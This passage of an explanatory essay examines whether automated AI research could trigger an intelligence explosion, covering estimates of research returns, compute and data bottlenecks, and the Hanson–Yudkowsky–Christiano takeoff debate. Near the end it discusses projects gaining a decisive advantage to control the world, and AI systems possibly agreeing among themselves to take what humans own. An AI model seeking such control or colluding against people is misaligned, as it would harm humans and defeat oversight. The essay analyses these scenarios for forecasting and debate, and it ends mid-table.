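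Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, because it relies on the same kind of neural networks as today's leading AI. They then adjust the figure of 1.4 upwards, because it covers better training methods but leaves out improvements that developers add after training, such as fine-tuning and software that lets a model use tools. They cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that these additions were worth as much as a threefold increase in training compute each year, about the same as the gain from better algorithms. Counting both would roughly double r. They suggest that abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again, and settle on a best guess of about 1 to 4, "though with high uncertainty".

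As a check, they looked at algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large datasets improved by about 28% a year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. That suggests an r of 4, but this estimate relies on the shortcut that failed for chess, and they advise taking it with "an especially large grain of salt".

Later work has mostly used lower values of r. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes 1.25, but that number comes from Erdil and colleagues, so it is not independent support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer estimate of about 1, assuming that the algorithmic efficiency of language models roughly triples each year and that the staff and chips devoted to research have also grown about threefold a year.

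That figure could easily be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every kind of software improvement is counted. With effort still tripling, r would be about 2.1. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running its own coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, r could be below 1. Cunningham and colleagues also used the shortcut, reasoning that progress in language models has been fairly steady.

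The condition for an explosion, r > 1, assumes that AI does all the research, so an r above 1 would not mean that an explosion had already started. Today AI does only part of the research, and Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. If AI did all the research, the evidence suggests that r would be near 1 or moderately above it, though values below 1 are quite possible.

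### How much progress would fit into a year

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how many years of AI progress, at the recent rate, software improvements alone could produce in one year once AI can do all AI research. They think it about 60% likely that the figure is more than three years, and about 20% likely that it is more than ten.

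They ran the growth equation many times with different values for its three main inputs. The initial speed-up in software progress ranged from 2 to 32 times, r ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, and the amount software could improve before reaching its limits ranged from 6 to 16 factors of ten. In their model, r falls and progress slows as software approaches those limits.

Much of the forecast depends on the initial speed-up. If software has supplied half of recent AI progress and the speed-up is eightfold, one year at that pace would bring four years' worth of progress, even if r is exactly 1 and there is no further acceleration. So someone who doubts that r is above 1 could still accept the 60% figure. But someone who thinks duplication would waste most of the extra labour has good reason to reject it.

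The limits of software are the most speculative part. Davidson said in a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that he had asked various people how, and by how much, software might become more efficient than the human brain, then had others review the answers. He agreed with critics that the true uncertainty is far wider than the model's range. A wider range would make the most dramatic explosions more likely, since software in some runs could improve much further before progress slowed.

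### Adding chips and the wider economy

This section has so far treated the stock of chips as fixed. Once AI also helps to design chips, make them or pay for them, r for software no longer has to exceed 1 by itself for growth to become explosive. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for explosive growth in an economy where research in each field can help research in the others. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback loops are stronger than the diminishing returns.

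Software and chip research can accelerate together even if progress in each would slow down alone. Suppose AI does all the research in both fields, and better chips replace the old ones straight away. The amount of AI labour then depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. If r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, doubling the labour leads to 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 of chip performance, or 1.2 doublings of AI labour. Progress accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1.

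Chips might add a lot to this sum, even if AI automated only a little of chip research. Eth and Davidson cite earlier work by Davidson that put r at about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though they say this may be somewhat too high. If AI labour counted for only 5% of chip research, so that 10% more of it raised the total effort by about half a percent, chips would add 5% of 5, or 0.25. Software would then need an r of only 0.75.

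Money creates another loop, because an AI company with a better model earns more and buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues say this is plainly happening already. Across a whole economy, better technology raises output, and people invest part of it in more machines. Erdil and colleagues model a simple version in which machines also do the research. They write output as A · K^α, where K is the stock of machines and α (alpha) measures how much output depends on them. Growth becomes explosive if r + α exceeds 1.

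In most economies today α is between about 0.3 and 0.4, because production also needs workers, whose number doesn't rise with investment. So r would have to be above roughly 0.6 or 0.7. If machines could do almost any job, α would be close to 1, and even an r of 0.25, the estimate for US productivity, would be enough. It therefore matters less that ideas get harder to find as AI becomes able to automate more of the economy.

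Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI. With software research fully automated and other sectors only 5% automated, growth reached within six years a mathematical singularity, where it becomes infinite. Bottlenecks did not change this as long as AI took over further tasks fast enough.

These additional loops are slower than the one through software because chip factories take years to build, so Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their main calculation. The simple sums above don't include such delays, so they show whether growth would eventually accelerate but not how soon, which depends on how long each round takes.

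### Would AI researchers face the same returns?

Every estimate of r comes from a period when people did the research, and r might be different when AI systems do it. Eth and Davidson treat automated research as the same process, with AI systems supplying the effort instead of people. This assumption is reasonable at the start, because they define full automation as AI that can stand in for any employee who works remotely. If a thousand AI systems can do what a thousand people did, they should get about the same results. The assumption becomes less reasonable as AI moves further beyond human ability.

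Duplicated work is the most obvious difference between AI and human researchers. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to waste less effort, because they can share databases in a way that people cannot share memories. If β were 0.7 and better coordination raised λ from 0.6 to 0.8, r would rise from 0.86 to 1.14, and progress would accelerate instead of slowing. But many copies of one model might tend to have the same ideas. If this lowered λ to 0.4, r would fall to 0.57. Past data give little guidance on λ, because the usual methods estimate the ratio of λ to β much more precisely than either number alone. For image recognition, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.

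Measuring research effort by headcount may also have made estimates of r too low. A field that grows quickly often has to hire less experienced or less able people, so its real research effort grows more slowly than its staff. Each unit of real effort has therefore achieved more than the estimate suggests. A company that runs twice as many copies of its best AI researcher doesn't lower the average quality of its researchers, which strengthens the case for an explosion.

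The β measured for people might not apply to AI either. People find many things hard because they can keep only a few facts in mind at once, and an AI may not share that weakness. One could argue, though, that the difficulty lies in the subject itself, and that an idea that depends on a long chain of earlier results is hard for anyone to find. Cunningham and colleagues think nobody yet understands these "returns to intelligence" well enough to write the right formula, and they recommend measuring directly how much more research gets done with each better model.

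Most of the AI data also track the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one uses when working. Eth and Davidson reply that training and running efficiency have improved at similar rates. In image recognition, OpenAI found that the compute needed to train a system halved every 16 months and the compute needed to run it halved every 15.

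The harder problem is that human researchers had more and more computing power for experiments, and Erdil and colleagues warn that counting only researchers can miss this contribution. Suppose efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of researchers gives an r of about 1.6. If chips account for half of the research effort and also triple each year, r falls to about 1.2. If the supply of chips then stopped growing, AI researchers would also have to make up for the missing experiments, which may not be possible.

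Some of the past gains in efficiency may also have depended on training ever larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that better algorithms cut the compute needed for training by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only about 1.5 for small ones. A method that helps only in very large training runs is of little use to a company that cannot afford one. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms indefinitely, but capabilities would stop improving until the company had more compute to use them.

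## The view that compute, experiments and data stay scarce

An AI company that could suddenly run a million AI researchers would still have only as many chips as it had the day before. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at the research group Epoch AI before co-founding the company Mechanize, think this would hold progress back, because AI research also needs chips to run experiments and data to train models, and adding AI researchers does not make either plentiful. Progress would then depend on what laboratories still had to build, run or measure.

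### Amdahl's law

The simplest version of this argument comes from computer engineering. Suppose a researcher spends two days of a five-day project thinking and writing code, and the other three waiting for an experiment to finish. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 3.2 days. If AI makes them instantaneous, it still takes three days, so the project can never go more than about 1.7 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the general rule. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, then

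overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the overall speed-up stays below 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. A tenfold overall speed-up is possible only if AI accelerates more than 90% of the work.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert applies the law to AI agents working in parallel. A researcher who directs three or four agents gets a lot more done. Some people can make good use of thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of three hundred useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same trouble before long, because agents built on similar models tend to come up with similar solutions. He also doubts that skill at improving a single metric, such as a model's error in predicting text, carries over to building a good model, which requires making many improvements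 work together. Under what he calls "lossy self-improvement", AI becomes central to building AI, but friction reduces the gains so much that progress looks more linear than exponential.

### A ceiling on research effort

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of experimenting. In practice, researchers can often think harder and run fewer experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function:

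R = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, L is labour (from people and AI together) and E is experiment compute. The weight α sets how much labour counts relative to experiments, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. If L and E are both set to 1 today, R is also 1.

Now hold E at 1 and let L grow. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the formula approaches

maximum R = (1 − α)^(1/ρ)

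The table shows the factor by which R rises when α is 0.5. The elasticity of substitution, which economists usually quote instead of ρ, is 1/(1 − ρ).

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
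| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

The top row is Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking and half experiments. Epoch AI used the second row in a post that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes. The figure of −0.4 comes from a study of how easily American factories replace workers with machines. Epoch AI argued that if AI research resembles manufacturing in this respect, a software-driven explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

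Even a high ceiling is a serious problem for an explosion, because ideas get harder to find and research effort that has stopped growing produces slower and slower progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out that the condition r > 1, where r is the returns to research, is enough only if the elasticity is above 1. At exactly 1, AI labour counts only in proportion to its weight α, so r has to exceed 1/α, which is 2 if α is a half. Below 1, with experiment compute fixed, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as research advances. If they did, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

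### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of the elasticity for AI research. They used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They inferred the elasticity from how companies responded to changes in prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to staff and companies respond by buying much more compute per employee, one can probably substitute easily for the other. If the mix hardly changes, each is probably of little use without the other.

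Measuring experiments by raw compute gives an estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which means that labour could easily replace compute and scarce compute would put no ceiling on progress. Counting only the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models lowers the estimate to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

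The answers differ because the largest models grew so quickly. A unit of compute became far cheaper relative to a researcher's salary, and companies moved their spending towards compute, as they would if it could replace staff. But full-scale experiments grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each one became more expensive relative to a researcher's salary. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, and when buyers do that as a price rises, they usually cannot do without what they are buying.

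Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Their count of full-scale experiments therefore never changes, and the second estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Both results could change if the true ratio drifted over the decade, though a wrong ratio would not matter if the true one stayed constant. Calculating compute prices in another way also lowers the first estimate to 0.89, just under the dividing line. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

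### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, thinks evidence from factories underestimates ρ. Such studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to machinery, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one.

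Studies of longer periods also find values of ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms need time to reorganise production before they can make good use of extra workers. Reorganising a factory takes years, but Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, for example by running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early. He adds that some routes to better AI need few large experiments, and that a company can choose the route least limited by compute.

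He also argues that a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. L and E both double, so R doubles too, whatever the value of ρ. Each improvement therefore raises the ceiling, and r > 1 is again enough for an explosion.

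Better algorithms do not let a company run more experiments if each one has to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. The world could therefore run fewer near-full-scale experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

Applying the formula to the past creates another difficulty for the sceptics. An earlier laboratory might have had a tenth of today's researchers and a ten-thousandth of today's experiment compute. If ρ is −0.4 and α is 0.5, an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would have sped up its work by only about 17%, and a sensible laboratory would have spent about 94% of its budget on compute. But Whitfill and Wu found that AI companies used to spend a larger share on staff than they do now. Sceptics could answer that models were tiny then, so a small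 computer was enough for full-scale experiments. They would then be counting full-scale experiments instead of raw compute, and would have to explain why progress continued while the number of those experiments fell.

Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, partly because he doubts that there is a low ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up progress. After talking to AI researchers, he finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman labour would speed up progress less than tenfold, and fairly implausible that it would do so less than thirtyfold. He grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. His range is still wide, since a thousand times as much labour would multiply research effort by 10 if ρ is −0.2 and by 32 if ρ is 0.

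He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) by a factor of 100,000 within a year. Anson Ho, who expects compute bottlenecks to be strong, gave a similar event about a 15% chance in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, so the two camps disagree more about the argument than about the odds.

### Algorithms that need scale

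Compute could also hold back progress because some algorithms help only in very large training runs, an effect the production function leaves out.

Ho and others estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and together these made training only 7.9 times as efficient. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for innovations they did not test, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

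Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The team compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better level. If both trends are extended to the compute budgets of 2023, early Transformers have a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text adds another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could reconstruct.

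Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from just two inventions, whose benefits grew as companies trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept scaling up one modern design and invented nothing new, its efficiency would still appear to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would not grow relative to an ordinary Transformer.

This matters for r, as Forethought accepts in a later essay, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). If efficiency would have grown half as fast without larger training runs, r would be half as large, which could easily bring it below 1. Good ideas are also harder to recognise when their value depends on scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A method can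 also look bad at small scale but work well at large scale, and a laboratory that tests ideas only on small models would discard it.

However, the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves to roughly ten thousand times as much compute, or more. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the totals considerably. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were preparing for it. If chips stopped getting more plentiful, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work well with a fixed amount of compute, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

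### Data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most "algorithmic" progress is progress in data. Ho finds this plausible. DeepSeek-V3 was released almost six years after GPT-2. If software had improved tenfold each year, it would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain such a gap. Meanwhile, developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text, text written by other models, and exercises designed by specialists. Surge AI, one of the companies that supply such material, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

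The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares the gains from newer training text with those from newer model designs. The experimenters took a published model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. Newer text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while newer designs cut it by a factor of only 3.7. The gains from newer text came from filtering and selecting existing web text, which is in limited supply. The experimenters warn that large models may benefit less from careful selection, and that the main value of better designs may have been to make very large training runs possible.

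If data matters this much, an intelligence explosion needs a continuing supply of better data, and people may not be able to provide it. Forethought identifies two problems. First, developers have so far improved their data mainly by drawing on what human experts know, but no expert can demonstrate how to do research better than any human. Second, AI systems learned today's methods from millions of articles, answers and programs that people wrote. When an AI invents a new method, no such material exists for it, so the AI's successors may understand the new method less well than the old one.

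Forethought expects both problems to slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it. AI systems could think for a long time to produce better examples, or practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Even if the lack of human examples makes every step take 50% longer, each step can still be shorter than the one before. But if good data becomes harder to make with every step, while ideas also get harder to find, the acceleration could end.

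Someone has to collect data about the physical world and about particular jobs. Forethought argues that an AI able to learn as efficiently as a person would not need much of it. If a thousand people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have some 300 years of experience to learn from. But companies may refuse to hand over such records, since many companies depend on knowledge that their competitors lack.

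### Chips, buildings and factories

A company that is short of compute can build more, but it has to wait longer for larger amounts. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated the delay at each level of investment.

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
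| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Have a new advanced chip factory built | 4–5 years |

On this estimate, each tenfold increase adds about a year. A simple extrapolation of OpenAI's growth would give it a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer delays would push that back to about 2035. Epoch AI also expects investors to wait for returns from each stage of expansion before they pay for the next.

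Builders in a hurry can shorten delays. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects normally take one to two years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so there is little sign of a general slowdown so far. But they also report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least twenty American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Smarter AI might speed up planning, and robots might one day speed up construction. But if an intelligence explosion is supposed to take months, even a one-year wait for chips means that most of the progress has to come from existing hardware.

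### Getting more from each experiment

How much an AI could achieve with existing chips depends partly on how well it chooses its experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill separately from programming. They wrote eight research tasks, such as selecting training text or fine-tuning a model, and gave each participant up to 40 hours on a single H100 AI chip. Participants decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same AI programmer carried out the experiments for everyone. Twenty-four human experts took part, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

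Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard with less than half the chip time. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

In the production function, this skill multiplies E, so it raises the maximum. If ρ is −0.4, making every experiment go 2.3 times as far raises it from 5.7 to 13. Extra thinking also seems to save some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, at 53% higher cost. The data are noisy enough that the true improvement could be zero, but their test comes much closer than any study of factories to measuring the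 relevant trade-off, between thinking and experiments.

TasteVal also supports part of Lambert's case. The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every fifteen months, much more slowly than their efficiency, with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. The human experts invented nothing new either, so the tasks may not require it. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four tasks, a condition common in real research, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half. The experiments were also small and quick to score, so the results cannot show whether good judgment about small experiments reduces the need for full-scale ones.

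Jaffe and Sherburn then asked whether better experiments could make progress self-sustaining. They started from a calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently raised it by about 9%. Their estimate leaves out skill at choosing experiments, which has recently grown by about 15% per point on TasteVal. If this skill is included, a laboratory where AI did everything would probably pass the threshold. But if a third of the research budget still went to people, the laboratory could not pass the threshold once experiments made up more than about 30% of spending.

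### What trials could settle

Past data will probably not show how well thinking can replace experiments, because companies increased their staff, their compute and the size of their models all at once. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that deliberate experiments are now the best way to find out. An AI company could randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to its research teams and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version in which AI agents supply the extra labour. They also suggest an even cheaper option, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

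The production function shows why a trial with AI agents would be more informative than one with human researchers. With α at 0.5, doubling the labour raises research effort by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if ρ is 0. That difference is too small for a realistic trial to detect or a manager to guess. With a hundred times the labour, research effort rises 3.9-fold if ρ is −0.4 and tenfold if ρ is 0. A company cannot hire a hundred times as many researchers, but it could give some teams a hundred times as many agents, or give others a small fraction of the usual compute.

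To tell the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model apart, the company would also have to vary the size of the models the teams work on. If teams limited to small models found improvements that held up in the next full-scale training run, near-full-scale experiments would matter less than the sceptics think. A trial of a few months would still measure only how teams cope at first. Davidson's argument is partly about what happens after a laboratory has rebuilt its methods around almost unlimited labour, and a company would have to do that before anyone could measure the result.

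## The view that rivalry between developers persists

An AI company that learned to do much better research on the same chips would still have competitors. How long it stayed ahead would depend on how soon they could copy, buy or independently discover its methods. Robin Hanson expects competitors to keep up, even if AI transforms the economy very quickly.

### Many small gains

In Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It works on a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and comes into the open only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He counted at most three occasions in history when tools that improved one another had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He argued that most tools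 need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson thinks the same is true of intelligence, which he regards as an average of many separate mental abilities. He later wrote that someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming might have imagined a blacksmith forging it alone and using it as a weapon.

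He also distinguished an AI system's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many smaller pieces that developers can add or replace. If AI improves mainly by gaining content, and developers buy content from one another, the whole industry can grow quickly without any one developer getting far ahead. To do that, a project would need a rapid series of architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold, but Hanson thought even that would be far too little for a small project to overtake the world.

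Hanson's book *The Age of Em* gives fifteen reasons to doubt a "local" intelligence explosion, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Two of the reasons are that architecture had made only a modest difference in sixty years of AI research and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. Muehlhauser considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea, but agrees with a reader that the studies Hanson cites are much weaker than the claims he bases on them.

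Hanson thinks one competitor can sometimes pull far ahead of the rest. An early form of life seems to have wiped out all the others. Farming and industry spread far more evenly, mainly, he thinks, because information leaked more easily. A leader gains more when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when one win helps with the next. The lead shrinks when firms buy parts from each other, follow common standards or own shares in one another. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list, so they disagreed mainly about which would matter most for AI.

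AI Impacts reports that examples of big, "lumpy" innovations could change Hanson's mind. The Transformer is a good candidate, since Gundlach and colleagues traced much of the progress in language models to it. But a big innovation gives one project a lasting lead only if others cannot copy it, and the other leading developers adopted the Transformer soon after Google researchers published it in 2017.

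### A slightly worse system comes first

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, added another argument in 2018. A slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the best one and usually almost as useful, so the world should change a great deal before anyone builds an AI capable of taking it over. He predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

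For output to double in four years, it must grow about 19% a year, several times the usual rate, so this "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with a faster takeoff. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to Hanson's picture of gradual change, in which gears make steam engines possible, and steam engines railways.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before any AI can improve itself very quickly, a slightly worse one will improve itself a little more slowly, and several developers will probably have similar systems. An AI that could have taken over the world of 2018 would then have to compete with systems almost as good as itself.

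Nuclear weapons are the biggest exception Christiano found. A bomb with slightly too little uranium for a chain reaction is far less destructive than one with enough. He thought the best argument for a sudden jump in AI was the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every model useful. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021.

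Language models have so far fit the first part of Christiano's argument well, since each new model has followed somewhat less capable models that were already useful. The prediction about economic growth is still open, because the world economy has not come close to growing 19% a year.

### How a lead could compound in private

Yudkowsky thinks a project's lead becomes more dangerous as the project depends less on everyone else. In 2008, a team with better software still had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and it could not improve either. If a project produced its own chips and electricity, each improvement would help it make the next one, and outsiders would gain nothing.

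One of his examples involves software copies of human brains that run ten thousand times as fast as a person. If one team got them working a day before its rivals, it could do 27 years of thinking in that day and use some of that thinking to make the copies faster. He argued that even if every team started out roughly equal, the race between them would be much less stable than competition between computer companies.

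He also doubted that AI systems could trade what they had learned. AI programs in 2008 had very different designs, and developers almost never transferred knowledge from one to another. A program that improved its own code could use the improvement immediately, but would struggle to sell it to a program built differently.

Hanson answered that futurists tend to overestimate how self-sufficient people and machines will be. They imagine independent colonies in space, although a colony under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build and few people want one. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade remain far ahead. An AI project that kept everything secret would also give up the income from selling its inventions.

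Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough for it to take control of the world. A project that used this advantage could create a singleton, a single decision-maker that no rival could threaten. He argues that if AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a few weeks, and the second-best project is six months behind, the first project will finish the transition alone. Countries developed nuclear weapons and rockets years or decades apart, so Bostrom thought gaps of several months or more between AI projects were quite likely. Hanson objected that Bostrom never explained how one project could improve its software faster than the rest of the world put together.

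Ben Hoffman modeled this disagreement in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. In his model, one project can win outright only if its extra intelligence benefits that project more than it benefits others. This requires that the AI improve faster by working on itself than by trading with the rest of the economy, and that the project keep its better algorithms private.

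In his model, an AI can spend its effort on improving its own software, S, or on earning money to buy hardware, H. Its intelligence rises with S^α · H^β, where α and β measure how much software and hardware matter. The AI becomes intelligent fastest if it spends this share of its effort on software:

share spent on software = α / (α + β)

The AI should spend half its effort earning money to buy hardware if software and hardware matter equally, and a quarter if software matters three times as much. Neither cheaper hardware nor higher earnings changes these shares. So even a very intelligent AI would keep trading for as long as more hardware helped it, which supports Hanson's view. But an AI that put most of its effort into secret software would come close to the one Yudkowsky describes.

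In the model, hardware is always for sale, but better algorithms never are. This roughly describes the situation of today's AI companies, which keep many of their methods secret, buy chips from a small group of suppliers that also serve their competitors, and earn money by selling access to their AI systems.

Selling access to a model makes it harder to keep the gains private, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, works even between models with different designs, since both can read and write text. Yudkowsky's point about trade has therefore held up poorly. But he was right that AI able to do skilled work such as biology research would probably be general. He thought Hanson expected specialised systems that could match a person only as a group, whereas one language model can now do many different jobs.

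Lasting rivalry between AI systems might not help people much. Yudkowsky pointed out that the systems could keep pace with one another while leaving humans behind, and might then agree to take what humans own. Hanson replied that AI systems would need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing anyone would put those rights at risk.

### What a lead is worth

A given delay puts a developer further behind when progress is faster. If capability grows by a factor of g each year, a developer that is t years ahead leads by a factor of gᵗ. Capability here means a quantity that can double, such as algorithmic efficiency, not a test score.

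| How far behind the rival is | Capability triples each year | Grows tenfold | Grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1 year | 3 | 10 | 100 |

A rival six months behind trails by a factor of 1.7 if capability triples each year, and by 3.2 if it grows tenfold. If the delay stays the same, this factor is constant when growth is steady and rises when growth accelerates. For example, if both developers follow the path described earlier for r = 1.2, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and the eleventh takes three. A six-month lead then puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2 at the start and slightly more than 4 after ten doublings.

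Whether a factor of 4, or even 100, would be decisive depends on what the leader could do with it. Yudkowsky argued that a country that built self-replicating machines a week before anyone else would still have to design weapons for them to make, and other countries would still have nuclear missiles. Turning a software lead into factories or armies can also take a long time, which would give rivals time to catch up.

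### How a race cuts testing

In the 2008 debate, Hanson warned that people can see any major new technology as a total war, in which their side must win by any means and share nothing. He wrote that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does. He wanted developers to seek ordinary profits and depend on one another instead. Yudkowsky disliked the term "total war" and thought that AI was naturally close to winner-take-all, whatever people called it.

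A simple model with invented numbers shows how a race can lead developers to test less than they would like. Suppose two equally capable developers are about to finish a very powerful AI, and the first to release it wins everything. Each month of testing, up to ten months, makes a developer's system ten percentage points more likely to be safe. If the first system released is unsafe, both developers face disaster. Each has a 50% chance of releasing first if they test for equally long, and a developer's chance falls by ten percentage points for every month it tests longer than its rival.

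If both developers test for ten months, there is no risk, and each has a 50% chance of winning. But if one cuts its testing to seven and a half months, its chance of a safe win rises to 56%. Its rival then has a reason to cut testing too. They end up at five months each, where neither can gain by changing its plan alone. At that point each developer has a 25% chance of a safe win, and half of the races end in disaster.

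This result assumes that each developer considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The next table also shows what happens if a rival's safe win is worth half as much to a developer as its own.

| Cost of each extra month of testing | Value of a rival's safe win | Testing by each developer | Chance of disaster |
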